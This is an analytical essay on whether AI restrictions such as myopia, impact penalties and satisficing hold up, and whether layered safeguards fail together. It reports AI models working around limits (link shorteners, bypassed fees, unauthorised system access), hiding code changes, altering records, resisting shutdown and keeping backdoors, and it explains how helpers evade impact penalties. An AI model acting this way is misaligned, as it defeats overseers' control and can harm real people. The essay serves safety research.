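Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) that a trained system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, although the rewards only served to adjust the network. He adds that the learned goals can be vague. Training on human approval rewards whatever pleases the raters, which can include flattery or hiding things from them.

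Learned goals can also affect behavior well beyond the training tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to.

The best defense of short-horizon training methods such as MONA is that they give no extra reward for having a long-term goal. Such a goal would have to arise by accident or exist before the training starts. That is reassuring for a randomly initialized network, but language models seem to give weight to the distant future before short-horizon training begins.

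The experiments in *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum one to sixty months later. Larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve more closely. Such a curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so distant rewards keep much of their value. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that models discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do. The usual formula values a reward *r* that arrives in *t* days at *r*/(1 + *kt*) today. With a typical human *k* of 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 today. With *k* = 0.004, near the top of the models' range, it is worth about $71.

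These preferences also change with the wording of the question. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt focused on the future, and that the models that handled this correctly also became future-oriented themselves.

Language models' answers to questions about money suggest that short-horizon training would have to remove an existing concern for the long term, though such answers are weak evidence of how a system would treat its own off-switch. MONA did remove an existing habit of blocking the camera, but only in a small grid.

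### Checking a model for myopia

A model is myopic if changing only what happens after its horizon never changes what it does. A tester could give the trading program two versions of the same day that differ only in what follows. In one, a small loss today would bring control of the exchange next month. If the program trades differently in the two versions, it isn't myopic. Identical trades are weaker evidence that it is, because a program that cared about next month and suspected a test would have a reason to trade normally.

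Testers would therefore also want to look inside the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, by swapping internal activations between runs to find which swaps changed its preference for sooner or later payoffs. They traced the preference to roughly the second half of the network. A simple classifier reading one layer distinguished short-term from long-term preferences with 99.2% accuracy.

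They could also shift the preference by adding a chosen pattern to the activations a few layers earlier. This multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, although adding more of the pattern made the model's writing worse. Doing the same at the layer where the classifier worked best had little effect. A check that measures a model's horizon almost perfectly may therefore be measuring something that hardly affects its choices, and a designer needs to know what drives those choices.

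Their other test used time horizons that the user stated. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In the critical questions, its deadline was one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mainly on which option was listed first. Of the 29 other models tested, only leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family answered correctly 95% to 100% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

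Greater ability therefore helps a model respect a given deadline, but we can't infer from this whether the model cares about what comes after it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues propose monitoring the relevant activations while a model works and intervening if they drift. Nobody had trained Qwen3-4B to be short-sighted, so their work illustrates how such a check might operate but doesn't test whether that training lasts.

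### Short training tasks and long ones

A designer might hope that a system trained only on short tasks would be incapable of long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) tested this by training systems to reach nearby target locations and then trying them on distant ones.

Their theory explains why the skill can carry over. Suppose a robot reliably reaches any target within 10 metres, and sets off towards a target 20 metres away exactly as it would towards a point halfway there. Then it will reach the 20-metre target and, by the same argument, targets 40 and 80 metres away. The proof assumes that the robot has mastered every short trip, wherever it starts.

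In practice, the success rate falls each time the distance doubles. A simulated four-legged robot trained on targets at most 10 metres away sometimes reached more distant ones, but no training method carried over perfectly. In a simpler navigation task, the best method kept about 80% of its success rate with each doubling, and others kept about half. If every trip at the training distance succeeds, then at eight times that distance the best method would succeed 51% of the time (0.8³) and the others about 12%.

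Given this result, limiting the length of training tasks is a poor way to guarantee that a system can't do longer ones. The result doesn't show that short training creates long-term aims, because the experimenters supplied the distant targets. A long walk is also just a series of short walks, whereas most projects that would worry anyone aren't made up of shorter versions of themselves. Myers and colleagues leave language-based agents to future work.

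### Goals that come with ability

A system that only predicts has no task for training to distort, but it could still take on the goals of the people it predicts. To predict a chess champion's next move in a recorded game, it has to work out what a player trying to win would do. If somebody plays the predicted moves, the system is in effect playing to win, although nobody trained it to win. Likewise, a model that continues a skilled negotiator's emails will write emails designed to get what the negotiator wants.

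Bengio makes the same point about language models. People wrote the training text while pursuing goals, so a model that reproduces the text's patterns reproduces those goals too. He thinks this may strengthen any tendency towards self-preservation, a common theme in human writing.

A model that predicts one word at a time can still learn to look further ahead. It reuses its computation on earlier words when it predicts later ones, so training also shapes that computation to help with later predictions. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training to predict the next word amounts to training to plan whole sequences. It also notes that the planning that researchers have measured is mostly short-term.

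*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model's internal states before it answers hold about its states later in the answer. When the model had to find a path through a network, the early states held information about steps well beyond the next one, but when the task depended only on local grammar, the information was concentrated near the next word. The models also kept information about correct answers they didn't give. Training on several words at once made the models look only modestly further ahead, so how far a model looks ahead depends more on the task than on how far ahead its training objective extends.

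A system can look ahead while composing an answer without aiming for any effect the answer might have. To stay non-agentic, it must use its knowledge of people only as evidence and never answer as if it were one of them, just as a detective can predict a burglar's next move without becoming a burglar. The Scientist AI tries to keep this distinction by sorting text into facts and claims. A chatbot that imitates people can't keep it, because its output is whatever the imitated person would have written. AlphaFold doesn't need it, because its protein data contain no agents.

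Unrequested motives appear in today's models. In case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes models that acted against their users' instructions in order to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. Some altered records or hid a change to code. These agents were trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, so the cases can't show that prediction alone would have produced such motives.

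### A system that changes itself

A long-sighted system has a reason to protect its present goals, since a future version with different goals wouldn't achieve them, but a myopic system has no such reason. Suppose the trading program can edit its own code, and finds an edit that makes today's orders slightly faster but also extends its horizon to a year. It makes the edit, because the longer horizon takes effect tomorrow, which the program ignores.

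A system that cares only about today has no motive to lengthen its horizon, because an edit that did only that would gain it nothing today. But if the system makes thousands of edits to itself for other reasons, a few may lengthen its horizon by accident, and a version that cares about next year has a reason to resist being changed back. Accidental edits that shorten the horizon are easier to reverse, so over time the changes most likely to last are those that make the system protect itself.

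Myopia therefore survives self-modification only if something other than the system protects it. People could forbid the system to edit itself, or check how each edit affects its horizon. The worry is smaller for today's models because developers already control changes to them. The weights don't usually change while a model works, and developers can retrain from an earlier version if something goes wrong. That control weakens as models do more of the work of building their successors. A myopic system that writes training code for approval today has no preference about its successor's horizon, so the successor will have whatever horizon the reviewers let through.

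Yudkowsky suggests one reason a system might pass its limits on to systems it builds. An agent that knows the helper it builds may have slightly wrong goals would want to limit the helper for the same reasons that people want to limit the agent. This requires the agent to care about what the helper does later. A myopic system doesn't, and a task system may stop caring when its task ends.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

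Task systems face a sharper version of the problem, which Stuart Armstrong described in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, as one version of the broom did. The satisficer in Armstrong's example values paperclips and has a threshold of nine, so it is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

If *U* is the satisficer's utility function, then in general

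E[*U* | a maximiser of *U* exists] ≥ E[*U* | a satisficer of *U* exists],

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected *U* and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Any plan that would satisfy the satisficer would therefore also succeed if it turned itself into a maximiser and left the plan to that. If the plan is complicated and the system can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is the simplest way to reach the threshold.

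A commenter gave a case where the satisficer can reach its target only by deciding in advance to act as a maximiser. It enters a game show with a target of nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. The satisficer knows that it would accept the nine, so its expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine, so its expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

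Other commenters object that this needs special circumstances. A satisficer that can already reach its target has no reason to become a maximiser, because staying as it is would be equally acceptable. But then an unstated tie-breaking rule decides whether it changes. Ties are constant for a satisficer, though rare for a maximiser, so the safety of the design depends on that rule.

Another objection is that Armstrong puts the threshold in the wrong place. He averages the possible outcomes and then compares the average with nine. A designer could instead cap each outcome at nine before averaging. Some researchers have since studied designs that aim for an average of exactly nine, so an average above nine also counts as a failure. The three rules lead to different evaluations of the same plans.

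| Plan | Average of at least 9 | Highest average after capping at 9 | Average of exactly 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make nine paperclips | Acceptable | Scores 9 | Acceptable |
| Take a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips | Acceptable (average 10) | Scores almost 0 | Unacceptable |
| Build a maximiser that makes a million | Acceptable | Scores 9 | Unacceptable |

Capping the score removes the absurd gamble, but as Armstrong replies, an agent that seeks the highest capped score is already a maximiser. Like the broom, it has a reason to overshoot, because making a million paperclips makes it slightly more certain that at least nine exist. Aiming for exactly nine on average removes the reasons to overshoot and to chase certainty. It still doesn't control how the agent makes them, so a harmful plan with the right average passes.

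Armstrong also tried requiring that the expected total never fall below the threshold after reaching it. The system could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once the total reached the threshold, because an estimate can't fall if no new information arrives.

A system forbidden to edit itself could still build a separate maximiser and leave it running after the task was finished. Armstrong says that writing a rule against unleashing "a maximiser or something similar" is very tricky. A quantilizer is a more promising approach. If the trusted people whose actions it copies would build an unrestricted helper once in a billion tasks, then with *q* = 1/1000 it will do so at most once in a million tasks. This works only as long as the trusted people rarely build such helpers, which is less certain now that programmers routinely launch agents to do their work.

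### A helper that escapes the impact penalty

An agent can also escape an impact penalty more easily through a helper. The attainable utility penalty measures changes in how well the agent itself could pursue its auxiliary goals. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot on a grid with a blue button, which earns its reward, and a red button, which stands for an auxiliary goal. The robot can build a second robot from nearby parts.

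The robot programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. While the robot builds and starts the helper, it could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so the penalty is zero. After that, the robot does nothing. Since the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, it stays at zero forever, and the helper presses the blue button without any restriction.

Turner and colleagues' longer comparison, in which the agent does nothing for several steps in both imagined futures, narrows this loophole. Because the robot really is doing nothing, the helper can't behave well in the imagined future and badly in the real one. But the penalty still measures only what the robot itself could do. In one of Armstrong's grids, the robot must take a long detour because walking near the red button would increase its power to press it. A helper can take the short route past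 the button without penalty as long as it doesn't press it, so the rule no longer stops the helper from gaining the power to press the button, only from pressing it.

Penalties on losing power hold up better than penalties on gaining it. If the robot has to give up its own legs to build a mobile helper, it can no longer reach the red button and incurs the penalty, unless the helper obeys its orders. But gaining power is the danger that matters most in a first superhuman system.

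Helpers are one case of a more general weakness. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by limiting its own future actions. For example, a robot that jams its steering so that it can't turn towards the red button may move straight past the button without penalty.

The obvious fix is to count the helper's power as well, but then the designer must define a helper. Armstrong asks how the rule should treat a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button, since it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose to turn. Another proposed fix penalises the robot for becoming better able to achieve its own task. A useful helper makes the robot's reward easier to get, so the robot is penalised for building one, and a helper that left the robot no better off wouldn't be worth building. But ordinary progress also brings a task closer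 to completion, so the designer has to penalise gains in power while still allowing progress.

With many auxiliary goals, an agent would have to satisfy many constraints at once to get around the penalty. Armstrong doubts that this would stop a capable agent, since he found ways around the simple cases himself and a helper built by the agent only has to lower the penalty. His argument concerns what an ideal agent would do on a small grid, and it assumes that building a helper is easy. That assumption is more plausible for agents that now write and run their own software than it was for the agents of a few years ago.

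### Memory, tools and loops

People can also remove a restriction without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that running even the Scientist AI in a loop that carries out its answers could turn it into an agent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) reviews methods that include hierarchical planning, tool use, reflection on past attempts and external memory. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that language models combined with separate planning programs or tools had achieved the best results in robotics and tool use. These additions don't work perfectly, and longer inputs alone don't fix a model's reasoning over long text.

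A loop can add a long horizon to a model that lacks one. Suppose a company has a myopic model that writes marketing emails one at a time and is scored on each one separately. The company runs a thousand campaigns, keeps the one that earned the most after a year, and gives that campaign's emails to the model as examples for the next round. The model still optimises only the current email, but the whole process optimises over a year. If misleading customers increases earnings over a year, the process will produce misleading emails, although neither the model nor anyone at the company was aiming for them.

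Running a non-agentic or short-horizon system in a loop can make it act as a long-horizon agent, so these restrictions last only while the owner controls who can run the system and what is built around it. Limits on a system's knowledge last better. A program that runs AlphaFold in a loop can search through millions of proteins, but it can't persuade anyone.

The best reply is that agency in a hand-written loop is easier to supervise than agency inside a neural network. People wrote the loop, so they can read it, log every step and stop it, which is why Bengio and colleagues assign experiments and tool use to the Scaffold. This works well when the code decides what happens next, but if the code only carries out whatever plan the model proposes, reading the code reveals very little about the plan.

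### Restrictions set by instruction

Incidents in 2026 show what current agents do when they run into a limit. All of the systems were general agents, and the limits were instructions, access rules and software settings, none of which came from the bounded designs. The incidents are therefore much better evidence about restrictions set by instruction than about restrictions built in by training.

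Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case, in which Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that protected some data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for internal evaluations, which replaced a limit that relied on the model's compliance with one that didn't.

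Cybersecurity tests produced more serious cases. Anthropic assessed four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were offline, but a configuration error let them reach the internet. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test with internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of that exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

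In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. The task was to retrieve one piece of data, which is about as limited as filling a cauldron. The models still took drastic steps to complete it, as Yudkowsky's broom example would lead us to expect.

The effect of an instruction varied between models. Anthropic's researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

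The trend between generations is encouraging. In a simulated version of one scenario, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no single cause for the original behaviour, but has some evidence that additional alignment training accounts for the improvement. So restrictions don't automatically weaken as models advance. Bengio nevertheless expects misbehaviour to grow more severe with ability unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. Both can be true, because a system that breaks its limits 30% of the time is more dangerous than one that does so 80% of the time if each failure does three times as much harm.

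## Whether several restrictions fail together

Any one restriction can fail, so designers would want to impose several. Engineers call this defence in depth and rely on it in nuclear plants and most other safety-critical technology. It works well against unrelated faults but badly against common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes how three of the restrictions could each prevent failures that the others allow when a system has to paint one car pink. With only a limited goal, the system might use enormous effort to make success slightly more certain. With only an impact penalty, it might use similar effort to reduce its side effects to zero. With only mild optimisation, it might settle on an easy plan that happens to fill galaxies with pink cars. A system with all three seems much more likely to paint the car and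 stop.

The restrictions can also protect each other. For example, a mild search may never reach a subtle flaw in an impact penalty that a hard search would be likely to find. Arbital still advises designers to make each part as safe as possible on its own, and to treat the others as a fallback they hope never to use.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a system has three restrictions, each of which fails 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

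Now suppose that half of each restriction's failures come from one shared cause that defeats all three, such as a training run that leaves the system with an aim nobody intended. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.05. In the other 95% of cases, each restriction fails separately with a probability *x* that brings its total to 10%:

0.05 + 0.95*x* = 0.1, so *x* ≈ 0.0526.

The probability that all three fail is

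0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501.

That is about 5%, or fifty times the figure for independent failures. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Share of each restriction's failures due to the shared cause | All of 3 restrictions fail | All of 10 restrictions fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

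When half the failures have a shared cause, adding seven more restrictions barely lowers the risk. The designer can lower it much further only by making the shared cause rarer or by adding a safeguard that still works when that cause is present.

### Seven methods, seven weaknesses

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai look for such causes among alignment methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They consider seven methods and ask whether each could fail under seven conditions:

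- **Cost:** developers can't or won't pay the method's safety tax, meaning what it costs them in ability, money or time.
- **Jumps:** ability grows to an extreme level, or grows suddenly.
- **Faking:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the method.
- **Spillover:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
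- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** models carry their alignment training over to new situations in dangerous ways.

In the table, "fails" means the condition could defeat the method, a dash means it shouldn't, and a question mark means Dung and Mai consider it unclear.

| Method | Cost | Jumps | Faking | Collusion | Spillover | Checking | Generalisation |
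|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback: another model rates them by written rules | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate: two models argue before a human judge | ? | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
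| Representation engineering: developers alter internal activations linked to ideas such as honesty | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks among weaker models and trains a stronger one on the results | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap, but they share nearly all their weaknesses because all three adjust a model that has already learned from human text. A developer who used all three would still have no protection under five of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering are a better combination. If the two are compatible and debate is affordable, dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both fail.

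The Scientist AI's only definite weakness in the table is the capability developers would give up by using it. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers will have strong reasons to use something else. This weakness differs from the others because a safeguard that nobody uses isn't part of the stack. The Scientist AI may also be hard to add to a stack, since its designers want to train it from scratch in a new way.

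Dung and Mai's table marks it as unclear whether rapid growth in ability would defeat the Scientist AI, but their text calls such growth a failure mode. They reason that agency may emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system, and that even a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it tools. The first superhuman system might arrive in a fast takeoff. If the text is right, combining the Scientist AI with any of the three cheap methods would then leave both layers open to the same danger. Dung and Mai also warn in the text of deception and collusion under iterated amplification, where the table has dashes.

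Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and they scored the methods by argument, not by experiment. The table lists the conditions under which a method could fail but not how often it would, so it can't supply the percentages needed for the arithmetic. They do cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which human feedback, training on good examples and adversarial training, even in combination, did not remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

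They also advise researchers to favour methods that fail independently, even over more reliable ones. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A new safeguard fails only 5% of the time, but it fails in 40% of the cases where the existing one does, so both fail at once 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time. With a cruder safeguard that fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one, both would fail at once only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of the time.

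### Scoring the bounded designs

Dung and Mai scored only one bounded design, the Scientist AI. The table below extends their approach to five restrictions and four conditions from earlier sections. This is an original analysis, and the entries are judgements about how the designs work, not measurements. It assumes that developers instil the restrictions by training.

| Restriction | Training instils a different aim | The system builds an unrestricted helper | People run the system in a loop | Reviewers misjudge its output |
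|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task limit | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Mild optimisation (quantilizer) | fails | partly | fails | – |
| Low impact | fails | fails | partly | – |
| Myopia | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| No goals | partly | – | fails | partly |

The most serious weakness the restrictions share is that they assume the trained system has the objective its designers specified. Developers would probably train several restrictions into the system in one run. If the network learned only to act restricted during that run, it could lack all of them afterwards. The trading program with a hidden ten-year horizon might also have learned that side effects lower its score only in the simulator. A goalless predictor is less exposed because its training specifies no aim that could go wrong, though an aim could still arise by accident.

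Developers can weaken this shared cause by putting some restrictions in ordinary code. They could write a quantilizer's random draw in a few lines, and Overman and Bayati's impact penalty already works outside the model it restrains. The scores and the trusted distribution would still come from trained models, but a flaw in one of those models would not necessarily appear in the model that proposes the actions.

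Running a system in a loop weakens every restriction in the table. A company can combine a hundred small tasks into one large project. A quantilizer's risk can multiply at each step, and a low-impact system that is restarted can end up measuring its effects against a world it has already changed.

Two safeguards can also share a weakness when one is defined in terms of the other. Arbital suggests defining an "abortable" plan as one the system can quickly convert into a low-impact plan at any time. If the impact measure overlooks a helper, as in Armstrong's gridworld, the impact penalty would miss the helper, and a plan could count as abortable even though the helper would keep running after someone pressed the abort button.

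The table suggests some better combinations. An impact penalty doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement, whereas myopic training with approval depends on it almost entirely, so a persuasive bad plan might get past the reviewer but not the penalty. Limits on knowledge and access are even more independent, because they don't depend on the system's aims. But greater ability could defeat limits on aims and limits on knowledge together, for example if a system with an unintended aim became good enough at research to look up the information its designers left out.

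### Restrictions that work against each other

Some restrictions interfere with each other. For example, an impact penalty has to count delayed effects, but a short-sighted system gives them no weight and may not foresee them. The agent that Turner and colleagues built passed the off-switch test when it looked nine steps ahead, but not when it looked only one step ahead.

They also found that using a short horizon in the penalty penalised the agent heavily just for moving. For example, suppose an auxiliary goal three steps away gives a reward of 1 on arrival. It is worth γ³ now and γ² after one step towards it. With γ = 0.996, the step raises the value by 0.4%. With γ = 0.5, the step doubles it, from 0.125 to 0.25, so an ordinary step counts as a large gain in power.

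The designer can avoid part of the conflict by separating the system's objective from the forecast of its effects. A system that optimizes only today's score can still lose points today for effects forecast for next year. But the system can't safely make the forecast itself, because it would score higher today by making its effects look harmless. A separate forecaster would have to predict much further ahead than the system it restrains, and the designer would have to make that forecaster safe too.

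*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) argues that a system needs to predict consequences to minimise side effects, so designers shouldn't try to limit its predictions. This conflicts with restricting what the system knows. A system that knows chemistry but little about people might not foresee that they will misuse a cheap new solvent as a drug.

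Better prediction also creates a problem, because almost any action in a chaotic world eventually changes the weather, and a system that predicts very well would foresee this. A strong impact penalty would stop it from acting at all, while a weak one might allow real harm along with the harmless changes. Lindner and colleagues conclude that very capable systems need a more intelligent measure of impact that can distinguish ordinary changes in the weather from a hurricane.

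Fixing one restriction can also undermine another. One proposal for stopping an agent from undoing its own success, as with the rescued vase, is to reward it for as long as the task stays complete. Lindner and colleagues point out that the agent would then lose reward if it were switched off after finishing. It would therefore have a reason to prevent shutdown and keep running, even though the main appeal of a task system is that it finishes.

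Other restrictions are alternatives to one another, so a designer can't count on all five as layers of protection. Mild optimisation and impact penalties moderate the pursuit of a goal, so they do little in a system without one. A quantilizer also needs a model that imitates trusted people, whereas the Scientist AI is designed not to imitate people because it would pick up their goals.

### What happened when people tested independence

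The best-known test of whether failures are independent comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voting rule picks the majority answer, on the assumption that different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

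Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. By the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding, not the instructions. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in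 *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicted, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different agents or programming languages didn't remove the overlap. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

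Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three voting together failed on 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed most of the individual mistakes and left the shared ones, as expected when failures have a shared cause.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve language models on 224 problems. Using five programs together raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain they would have given if they had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was 24%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones, and a first superhuman system would need protection most in edge cases.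 Separate restrictions trained into one network may be more like programs from one model than programs from different models.

### When the safeguards are language models

Some layers would be AI models, including MONA's overseers and the guardrail that LawZero proposes. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a general architecture with one or more "independent supervisory models", and gives the Scientist AI's Predictor as an example. The value of adding such models depends on how independent they are.

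In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. The errors of more accurate models were more similar, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure.

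The overlap also appears in forecasting, which a guardrail would have to do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are errors in answers rather than failures of a restriction, but a guardrail that wrongly forecasts that a plan is harmless makes the same kind of error.

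Some pairs of models are much less alike. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. For models acting as judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. A weaker but dissimilar judge may therefore add more protection than a second strong one. However, Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.74 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, so developers would have to measure the overlap for each kind of task.

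### Measuring the overlap between restrictions

Developers could apply the method of Nogueira and colleagues to restrictions. They would run a system through the same *T* situations several times, with one restriction switched on each time, and record where it failed. If one restriction fails in *F₁* situations and another in *F₂*, independence predicts that both will fail in

*E* = *F₁F₂* / *T*

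of them. Suppose an impact penalty fails in 40 situations out of 1,000 and a mild optimiser in 50. Independence predicts 2 joint failures. If there were 20, about 13 standard deviations more than expected, the two would almost certainly share a cause.

Besides testing restrictions in pairs, developers would have to count how often all of them fail at once, because pairwise results can underestimate that rate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) estimated from the pairwise correlations among 15 leading models that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions. The actual figure was 3.3%, thirty times higher.

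Developers would also need to test many trained systems. If a training run gives a system the wrong aim, every restriction in that system may fail, and thousands of tests on another system wouldn't reveal it. Developers could train many copies from different random starting points and count those in which several restrictions fail. They could also deliberately create a shared cause of failure, by giving a model a hidden long-term goal or a trigger like the one in Hubinger's experiment, and see which restrictions still hold. They could start with Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, which would need little setup because they already include an off-switch and several kinds of side effect. They would have to repeat the tests on larger models, since models' errors tend to become more alike as the models become more capable.

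Such tests could detect a large shared cause. If it defeats the whole stack in 5% of trained systems, testing about sixty systems would give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. But the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when the required reliability is extremely high. Two restrictions that each fail in one system in a thousand would, if independent, fail together in one in a million. To be 95% confident that the joint rate was that low, developers would need to train and test about three million systems without seeing a joint failure.

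## Whether bounded designs survive competition

Restrictions protect people only if the developers of the most capable systems adopt them. Dung and Mai expect developers to pass over the Scientist AI because it will be less capable than ordinary models. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics, argues more generally in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016) that systems which only inform people will lose to systems that act, because agents earn more money and learn better.

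### Why tools tend to become agents

The first half of the argument is that keeping a person involved limits a system's speed. Speeding up one step of a process helps only until the other steps take nearly all the time, a rule called Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, a faster program can at most double the speed of the whole system. A rival that removes the person will reach the good trades first.

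Skipping the human check saves a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI needs nine hours to write a piece of software and a person needs one hour to check it. Skipping the check saves 10% of the time. If a later AI writes the same software a hundred times faster, the writing takes about five minutes and the check still takes an hour, so skipping the check saves about 92%.

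The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders, but later they mainly picked among moves programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click.

Buyers also want results more than information. A driver who asks for a route, for example, wants to reach the destination. Branwen accepts that unusual situations, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects that the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

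The second half of the argument is that an agent can learn from less data because it can choose what to look at next, whereas an ordinary predictor learns from whatever data its builders collected. Suppose an engineer wants to know at what temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees an alloy cracks. A system that picks its own tests can start at 500, halve the range each time, and find the answer to within a degree in ten tests. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand.

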